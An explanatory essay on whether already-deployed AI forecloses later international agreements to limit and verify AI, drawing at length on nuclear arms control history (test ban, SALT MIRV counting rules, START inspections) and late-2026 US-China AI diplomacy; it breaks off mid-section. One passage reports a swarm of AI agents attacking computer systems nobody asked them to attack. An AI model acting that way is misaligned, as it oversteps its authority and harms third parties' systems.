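# Whether AI systems already deployed rule out later agreements to verify and limit AI

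## How deployment could rule out a later agreement

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would be a bargain between states about how they build or use it, such as a cap on the computing power used for any one system or a ban on some military use. The nearest precedent is nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over tests and missiles while both already had large arsenals. AI negotiators would start from a similar position, because companies have already sold the chips, released the models and signed up the users, and investors have already paid for the data centres. This may have ruled out some agreements and only made others more difficult, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

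An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer produces the file in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. The finished file can be copied like any other. Some developers keep the file on their own computers and sell access to the model over a network, an arrangement called a hosted model. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run for as long as they like.

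### Terms

The *installed base* is everything already built, sold or in use when an agreement is being negotiated: hardware, copies of software, and the people and firms that rely on them. For AI, it includes the chips in a data centre, the copies of an open-weight model on students' laptops and an insurer that uses a chatbot to handle claims. A *limitation agreement* caps, bans or slows an activity or the possession of something. An example would be a treaty that forbade the United States and China to train any model using more than an agreed amount of computation. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For example, inspectors might compare the usage logs of a data centre's chips with the training runs its owner reported.

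A *baseline declaration* is a party's opening statement of what it holds, which later checks use as their starting point. An AI version might list every large data centre in a country, with the number and type of its chips. If the list is wrong, the other side cannot tell whether an unlisted chip found later reflects a clerical error or a breach. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which it uses without entering the other side's territory. A satellite that detects heat from a data centre's cooling plant would be an example.

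*Foreclosure* is the loss of a possible agreement because of what the parties have already deployed. It is *strict* if no feasible terms remain. For example, no treaty could now guarantee the deletion of every copy of a model that a million people have downloaded. Foreclosure is *weak* if an agreement is still feasible but would cost more, as when a government has to compensate the owners of a data centre that it could once have refused to permit. Proving strict foreclosure requires showing that every version of the agreement, including partial ones, is infeasible.

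### Five ways deployment narrows the choice

A cap depends on an accurate count of what it limits, and deployment can make that count unreliable. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is fairly visible because it draws power, needs cooling and depends on a narrow supply chain. Its purpose is not visible, since the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to tell apart from other things, whereas a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, in a plant full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Each new commercial use of a data centre makes it a little more like the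 fermenter, because the inspector has more innocent activity to sift through and the owner has more to lose by letting the inspector look.

Copying poses a different problem. Unlike a missile taken from its silo, a model file can leave its developer's computers while the original stays there, and there is no record of how many more copies are made. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have what Daley calls "information, not a warning". Strict foreclosure is most plausible here, but it rules out only an agreement to recall that particular model. An agreement could still cover models that have not yet been trained, and the provider of a hosted model can still switch it off.

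Dependence could also make a later agreement harder, because users and governments that have reorganised work around a tool will resist losing it. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, reports that many countries in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, and that anxiety over access has also made middle powers less keen on strict governance. Much of that anxiety is about missing future systems, so the systems already deployed only partly explain it. Everyday use has not yet turned the public against all restraint. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 55% of American respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the question was about development, and people might answer differently if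 asked to give up tools they already use.

Investors and government agencies also acquire a stake. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), companies such as Anthropic are already helping the US government adopt advanced AI, even after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

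Yet in September 2026 some of the people with the most money at stake asked for a slowdown. One, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though he was explicit that this does not mean halting training (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Their request makes some sense, because a firm that already has customers can accept a rule that stops everyone from racing ahead. Money invested in existing systems is probably a bigger obstacle to *rollback* (removing, disabling or reducing something already deployed) than to a limit on the next generation.

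Unequal holdings of computing power make a limit harder to agree on. Suppose that one state has 100 units and its rival has 20. An equal ceiling of 50 would make the leader scrap half its stock while the rival could still more than double. Freezing both at present levels, or halving both, would preserve the leader's five-to-one advantage. If the two had agreed on 50 before either had built anything, neither would have had to scrap anything. Daley adds that expectations also matter. If both sides think that a temporary lead will fade, each may gain from a modest exchange of warnings, such as advance notice of very large training runs. If a big enough lead could become permanent, the laggard may still welcome the exchange, but the leader has no reason to join. The gap in installed chips affects the leader's choice, but so would a gap in talent or unreleased research, and an agreement on chips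 would not remove either.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the general form of this worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), calling it a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows its harmful effects well enough to say what the change should be. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong, rather than concluding that control is hopeless.

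The main criticism is that he separated the two stages too sharply. People often know something useful early on, because developers build a technology for a purpose, and others can examine that purpose before any harm appears. Governments can also act late. They took lead out of petrol long after refineries, engines and drivers had adapted to it, and the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, did so in 2021. The delay did a great deal of damage, but widespread use did not make the ban impossible. This would suggest that the dilemma is a reason to expect weak foreclosure, but not by itself a reason to expect strict foreclosure. Acting earlier is also not always better for AI, if Amodei is right that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

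### Who decides that verification is good enough

People who claim that deployment has made an agreement impossible often argue that there are too many chips, or too many copies of the AI systems, for anyone to verify a limit. The history of nuclear testing suggests that this is only partly a claim about engineering.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. As Daley stresses, no technical expert had derived either number. Each was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, weighed against the risk that inspectors would also spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection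 procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed with Britain later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

Science did set some bounds on the argument. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what a cheat would risk if caught. Both sides had real technical points, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from them.

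A limit on AI training would raise similar questions about how large a secret training run monitors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon, and at what point more efficient methods would make the agreed measure of computation useless. Daley expects the answers to affect one another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of espionage. The installed base makes this cycle worse because there are more secrets to protect in a data centre full of unrelated business. But a government that badly wants a deal can decide to tolerate more doubt, which makes an "unverifiable" agreement feasible without any change in the technology.

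So 1963 is a poor example of strict foreclosure, because negotiators still agreed on a partial test ban after failing to get a comprehensive one. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, though that treaty has still not entered into force. Daley doubts that AI negotiators would have that much time.

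### AI diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that caps AI development or lets either side inspect the other. The idea was seriously discussed in September. In his essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an episode involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each leading company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, while admitting that compliance would be hard to verify. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk also asked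 the industry to slow down. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools that deliberate pacing would need, and add that the science of verification is still at an early stage.

President Trump rejected the idea within days. According to Stanciuc, he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that he also blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer reads that as a reaction to the rivalry with Washington and thinks it could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The reasons on record concern who gets ahead, and neither government said that existing chips or models had made a limit unworkable, so the present deadlock is weak evidence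 that deployment has ruled out a later agreement in any way. Chatham House is more pessimistic about the two governments' underlying interests. It argues that Washington has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that durable governance may have to wait for a crisis.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord whose terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating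 ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The other was a hotline. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel falls far short of verification, since each side would learn only what the other chose to report. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

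Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account named no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to an agreement limiting AI, but Bessent described no way to verify it. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week.

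In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked instead for American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

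## Counting multiple-warhead missiles in the SALT talks

In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators got past a dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the test ban treaty. Their successors had less room to avoid the problem that way. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, each government could already use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but not the warheads on the missiles inside them. The United States was about to deploy missiles that carried several warheads each.

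Missiles of the early 1960s carried one warhead each. A new design, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), put several on one missile. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A MIRVed missile carries its reentry vehicles on a small manoeuvring stage called the bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus turns, adjusts its speed and releases one vehicle, then adjusts again and releases the next, so that each falls towards its own target.

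Satellites cannot photograph the bus or its warheads, which sit under a nose cone on a missile in a silo with a heavy lid. The silo looks the same from above whether the missile carries one warhead or ten. A crew can also replace a single-warhead front end with a multiple-warhead one without altering the silo, and the Soviet Union had tested some of its missiles with both. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, concluded that only thorough, repeated physical inspections could establish how many warheads a missile carried.

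Flight tests revealed much more. A bus has to release its reentry vehicles in flight, where the other side's radars can track them, and no military would rely on a bus it had never flown. Lowenthal cites US defense secretary Harold Brown, who told senators in 1979 that a missile needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable, and that American sensors could track enough of them. Each side could therefore observe the other acquiring MIRVs, but after the tests ended it would have to guess where the MIRVs were.

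### The missed ban

The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads without adding missiles, and they could swamp the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Talks were due to start that autumn. Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that President Johnson's instructions left room for a MIRV ban, because the American delegation was to refer any Soviet proposal for a halt to Washington. The talks did not take place that autumn because Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and did not begin them until November.

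Those months mattered because testing continued. By June 1969 the Americans had flown seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman, their main intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. In April, Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon to propose a joint moratorium on testing. That summer the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on the new missiles, and its report included sections on the "point of no return" and on how a state might cheat on a moratorium.

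Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the delegation, wanted a freeze he called "Stop Where We Are", which would have halted new ICBM launchers, MIRVs and ABMs together. His agency calculated that without a freeze, 400 large Soviet SS-9 missiles with eight warheads each could launch 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that "a moratorium implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviets, and when the delegations met in Helsinki at the end of the year, neither side brought up MIRVs.

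In March 1970 Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970) that banning only the deployment of multiple-warhead missiles would require "highly intrusive random on-site inspection", which the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. A ban on flight tests would not require such inspection. The ban would have to cover all multiple and manoeuvring reentry vehicles, and Spiers also wanted both sides to announce missile firings in advance and confine them to agreed ranges. The State Department believed that the Soviets had not yet tested enough to make such a ban impractical, but the Defense Department disagreed.

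Spiers acknowledged that the Americans had tested enough to stop at once and still deploy MIRVs with confidence, so the Soviets might not want a test ban that would stop them from catching up. He called this a "negotiability problem rather than a verification problem", but added "at least so far as we are concerned". That qualification matters because a test ban would have given Moscow very little information about American deployments. The United States could have filled its silos with MIRVs without another test flight. Washington could have used the ban to check on Moscow, because the Soviets had no MIRV and could not get a reliable one without testing.

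Later that month Nixon ordered his officials to prepare four negotiating options. Only one of the four in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* included a MIRV ban. But Congress was pressing for one, and in April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a suspension of new strategic deployments. The proposal the Americans took to Vienna therefore offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, though it allowed production and required on-site inspection. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and no inspectors.

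Each side had proposed limits that left open the activity it needed. The Americans had a proven design and could have manufactured MIRVs by the thousand and stored them, while the Soviets still had to flight-test theirs. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), apparently an American briefing note, blames the Soviets for the failure, arguing that the United States had offered to limit the activities that were easiest to verify, while the Soviets had preferred to limit those that nobody could verify without the inspectors they refused to admit.

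That account describes the two proposals accurately but leaves out how Washington chose its own. Kieninger argues from the White House papers that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, added the inspection demand so that Moscow would reject the proposal. In an interview for the broadcaster WGBH, a member of the American delegation recalled asking for permission to add a production ban and keep the rest of the proposal, including inspections, but Washington refused. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that critics would call the offer unreasonable. His committee, the State Department, Smith's agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban on MIRVs and ABMs without inspecting Soviet missile bases.

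The US Air Force began installing Minuteman III, the version of the Minuteman missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), in North Dakota in June 1970, though Kieninger dates the first American deployment to 1971 or 1972. The Americans completed the MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. After that, in Kieninger's reading, the Soviets could no longer accept a ban that covered only flight tests.

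The Interim Agreement that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 froze the number of launchers but did not limit MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054. The administration was not worried about the gap because American missiles carried more warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the American force came to about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet force to about 3,700. That comparison held only while the Soviets had no MIRVs. They began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM force.

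In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he regretted not having considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the talks began. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) describes this as the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. Arms Control Wonk (2016) says such laments lack candour, since everyone involved had known that warhead numbers would rise steeply. Documents from 1969 mostly support the harsher judgement, as Smith's agency had given the White House the arithmetic that year. Kissinger does seem to have misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up.

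### How SALT II counted what nobody could see

Once both sides had MIRVs in their silos, they tried to cap them rather than ban them. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each side, but not on how to identify those launchers. A year later an American negotiating paper, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed MIRV verification as unresolved, though its drafters expected to settle it before an agreement was signed.

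The solution was a *counting rule*, an agreed convention for how an object counts against a limit when its true state cannot be seen. FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the SALT II treaty, shows how the parties built it up:

1. If a side had ever flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the side had also flown it with a single warhead.
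2. If a side had developed and tested a launcher type for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside. The parties exempted only launchers that they used for testing and training.
3. If any launcher was found to contain or launch a MIRVed missile, that launcher counted, and so did the rest of its type.

American officials shortened this to "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The parties then listed the existing types by name, so that nobody could argue later about which ones qualified. There were three American missiles on the list and four Soviet ones. The numerical limits sat inside one another:

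| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles alone | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs alone | 820 |

A launcher limit would have meant little if each side could keep adding warheads to its missiles. The negotiators therefore capped the number of reentry vehicles on each existing ICBM type at the most that its owner had flown on it before May 1979. The cap was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, and seven for Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed Minuteman III with more than three and stated that it had no plans to. A side could still have practised releasing extra warheads by having the bus, the part of the missile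 that releases them, go through the motions without letting anything go, so that radars detected no additional objects. SALT II therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test as well as the number of objects released.

All of this depended on each side being able to watch the other. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, not to cover silos in ways that would block the view, and not to encrypt a missile's test signals where that would impede verification. They also agreed on a baseline declaration, a database of each side's weapons by category, and would update it at regular meetings of a joint commission. The commission had no power to rule on complaints, but Lowenthal explains that the parties could raise problems there and bargain over them.

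US President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Look-alike silos and bombers

Under the type rule, the other side's uncertainty about what a silo held counted against the silo's owner. A state that put single-warhead missiles in MIRV-type silos would use up part of its MIRV allowance without getting any multiple-warhead missiles in return. The Soviets had done this at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

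The two fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that the Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some held the older SS-11, which was not MIRVed. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* told Kissinger in September 1976 that American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many launchers held each missile. The Soviets had just said in Geneva that they would count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher as MIRVed except those at these two fields. They said most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs.

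If the Soviets were telling the truth and every silo was full, at least 91 of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs. The type rule would still count all 180 as MIRVed. The Soviets had an obvious reason to object, because the miscount would use up at least 91 of the 820 MIRVed launchers that SALT II eventually allowed on land, or 11%. But if the Americans had accepted a special count for the two fields, they would have had no way to notice when crews replaced the SS-11s with SS-19s.

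The Soviets countered by pointing to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the US Air Force kept 150 single-warhead Minuteman IIs and 50 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs in silos that looked much alike. They argued that if appearance decided the matter in Ukraine, all 200 missiles in Montana should count as MIRVed. The United States was already planning for 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 MIRVed Poseidon missiles on submarines, 1,046 in all. Another 150 would have brought the total to 1,196, leaving room for only four more missiles under the limit of 1,200, while a single new Trident submarine carried 24.

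The final text favoured the Americans on this point. It counts every ICBM launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas as MIRVed and has no matching clause for Malmstrom. The parties also agreed that it must be possible to tell from the outside whether any launcher they later built or substantially altered was for MIRVed missiles. But they exempted construction and conversion programmes already under way when they signed, and for existing silos they had to settle for a counting convention.

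Aircraft posed the same problem in a worse form, because one airframe can be a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. The negotiators settled on the "functionally related observable difference", a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can do a particular job. A lack of bomb-bay doors would qualify, but a stripe of paint would not, because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do. The Soviets had 31 Myasishchev tankers of the same type as one of their heavy bombers, and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty entering into force. The Americans in turn agreed not to count the Tupolev-142, a naval relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, as long as it kept its anti-submarine configuration.

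For bombers already in service, the parties relaxed the standard. A B-52 with long-range cruise missiles had to look different from one without them, but the difference did not need to have any function. The US Air Force later added a small curved fairing where the wings of its cruise-missile B-52s met the fuselage. The Soviets could use satellites to identify the aircraft the Americans had declared as carriers, but the fairing did not prevent the Americans from fitting cruise missiles to other B-52s. The ceilings did not cover the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range the two sides never agreed on, and Brezhnev gave a separate assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

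### Cruise missiles at sea

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies to its target under power. Cruise missiles were much harder to count than ballistic missiles because flight tests, which had revealed MIRVs, were of little help. Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles and SALT II explains that an observer cannot reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its exterior, its test flights or the platform that carries it. Range depends partly on how much fuel the missile carries, and a conventional warhead can replace a nuclear one inside the same body.

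SALT II avoided this problem for missiles on aircraft by counting the bombers. A cruise missile type counted as long-range if it had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, and bombers of any type equipped to carry it counted against the ceiling of 1,320. The treaty also limited how many of these missiles bombers could carry, to 20 each on existing types and an average of 28 across the whole force. Bombers were a reasonable unit to count because heavy bombers are large, are based at known airfields and have few other uses.

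A warship is a poor unit for counting nuclear weapons. It may carry dozens of missiles for use against other ships or targets ashore, most of them conventional, and it would go to sea whether or not any were nuclear. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to buy about 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, of which about 750 would be nuclear. The type rule would have counted all 4,000 as nuclear, overstating the number by a factor of five. To count only the nuclear ones, inspectors would have had to board ships and look into launch tubes, but the Navy's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

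So the negotiators left these missiles out of the main treaty, which defines cruise missiles as those on aircraft and, for a separate ban, those in launchers fixed to the seabed. A protocol banned both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on ships, submarines and land launchers, but it allowed testing and lasted only until the end of 1981, before the Americans expected to have any ready. In 1991, alongside the next treaty, the two sides made political declarations that neither would deploy more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. They agreed to tell each other their plans every year but made no provision for checking.

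In July 1989 Soviet officials let a group of American scientists hold a radiation detector against a launch tube on the cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea, and the detector picked up the nuclear warhead inside. To count warheads this way, inspectors would have had to get that close to every tube on every ship, which neither navy wanted. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately announced that they would take nuclear cruise missiles off their ships in normal circumstances, which both governments had found easier than letting the other side count them.

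### From attributed warheads to inspected ones

In May 1982 President Reagan proposed to limit warheads themselves, with 5,000 for each side and no more than 2,500 of those on ICBMs. This made the overcount much more serious. Lowenthal calculated the effect of counting each missile at the highest number of warheads its owner had ever tested on it. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total, but at the tested maximum of seven they would count as 3,850. To get under 2,500, the Air Force could have kept only 357 of them and no other ICBMs. The rule would also have encouraged each side to load more warheads, since a missile carrying three would count as seven anyway.

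The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, replaced the tested maximum with an attributed number that the parties negotiated for each missile type. Minuteman III counted as three warheads and the SS-18 as ten. In the text that Equipo Nizkor reproduces, the ceilings fall in phases, with one stage allowing 7,950 attributed warheads and a final limit of 6,000 taking effect seven years after entry into force. Counting a missile at less than its tested maximum was tolerable because Moscow had by then accepted inspectors, beginning with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under START I, each side could inspect up to ten of the other's missiles a year to confirm that they held no more reentry vehicles than the agreed number.

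An attributed number is a convention, and it could also be too low. Under START I, a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Both governments knew the official total was wrong, and accepted it because they understood how it was wrong.

New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads on each deployed missile, about forty years after the two countries had started by counting silos. Each side declared how many reentry vehicles each missile carried, under a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile and watched the hosts remove its nose cone. They then counted the objects underneath, which the hosts could cover to protect the design. Each side could make up to ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. Bombers still counted as one warhead each.

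Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein noted that week, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), that the two countries had no bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, and mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits and that Washington had declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China.

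As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic warheads, and neither country may inspect the other's. Negotiations on a replacement treaty had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but its account of the meeting mentions no limits.

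The unused warhead spaces on existing missiles are now a separate concern. The US Air Force finished reducing its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each in 2014, and many of them could carry more again. A Russian envoy quoted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) said that the United States had not announced any increase but had confirmed that it was ready to use this spare capacity. He has an interest in saying so, but without inspections, Moscow has no direct way to see whether a Minuteman in its silo carries one warhead or three.

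### What the Americans lost in 1970

An American document from the spring of 1973 suggests that deploying MIRVs did not in itself make a verifiable limit impossible, even if nobody could count them. By then the United States had hundreds of MIRVed missiles in silos and submarines. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that a total MIRV freeze would be "verifiable with high confidence". He was right, because the Soviets had still not flight-tested a MIRV and the Americans would have detected a test.

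The terms of that freeze were the problem because they favoured the United States, which would have stopped at 350 MIRVed Minutemen and 416 Poseidons while the Soviet Union had no MIRVed missiles. Kissinger expected the Soviets to reply with an equally one-sided proposal, such as a demand that the Americans dismantle theirs. Nixon approved a narrower version, which covered only land-based missiles and left the Trident submarine programme alone. Brezhnev flatly rejected it that May. In an August telephone call that Kieninger quotes, Kissinger described the American position on MIRVs as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

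In 1970, the two sides lost the chance for a ban that treated them equally and that each could verify from outside the other's territory. Testing did more than deployment to end that chance. If the Air Force had removed every Minuteman III from its silo in 1971, the United States would still have had a proven design, and the Soviets would still have needed inspectors to be sure that it was not being redeployed. Once the Soviets had finished their own tests, a ban would have needed inspectors on both sides.

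For about fifteen years that was in practice the same as strict foreclosure, because the Soviet government would not admit inspectors and the American military did not much want them either. This ended when Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have eliminated every MIRVed ICBM, with inspections. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Weak foreclosure still describes the case better than strict foreclosure, because the two governments had agreed on a verifiable ban on land-based MIRVs when both had thousands of such warheads in place, although the delay was expensive and the ban never covered submarine-launched missiles.

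Deployment also made a ban politically harder. In 1969 a ban would have required the Pentagon to give up a programme that was still in testing. By 1973 it would have meant forgoing 200 planned Minuteman conversions and probably Trident, and the Defense Department refused. According to Kissinger, the State Department by then supported a total freeze mainly to show Congress that the administration had tried.

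On the American side, the failure in 1970 had little to do with verification. In October 1969, months before anyone wrote the inspection clause, Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". The Pentagon did have a serious technical worry, but it was mostly about missile defence. It feared that the Soviets might secretly upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles into ABMs, and that the United States would then want MIRVs to get through. Spiers and his colleagues thought strict limits on radars would deal with that.

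It is much less certain that the Soviets would have accepted a ban. The delegation member in the WGBH interview said that senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even one that left them behind. Kissinger did not believe it, and Moscow's own 1970 proposal did not restrict testing. Washington never offered a ban on testing, production and deployment together, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have agreed to one. The most one can say with confidence is that verification did not prevent a MIRV ban in 1970.

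Verification did become a constraint later, when the two sides wanted to allow some MIRVs but not others. In 1973 the Defense Department suggested that each side might deploy 550 light ICBMs with MIRVs. Kissinger warned Nixon that the United States would then have to assume that all 1,100 Soviet light missiles eventually had them. One observed test would have been evidence of a breach under a complete ban, but a partial limit made the tests legal, so the two sides argued instead about silos that looked the same whether or not their missiles had MIRVs.

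For AI, this suggests looking for a step that developers cannot skip and outsiders can see. A very large training run is the obvious candidate, but unlike a missile test over the Pacific, it can pass for ordinary commercial work.

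## Existing stocks of nuclear material

Counting rules worked for missiles because satellites could at least detect the silos, but satellites cannot show how much plutonium and enriched uranium a country has made since it began production, which the United States did in the 1940s. For more than thirty years, diplomats have tried to open negotiations on a treaty to stop all states from producing more for weapons, and the main obstacle has been the material that already exists.

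A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium (HEU), plutonium, or both. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant makes HEU by raising that share to 20% or more, usually to around 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel in a reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium from the waste.

### The dispute over a cut-off treaty

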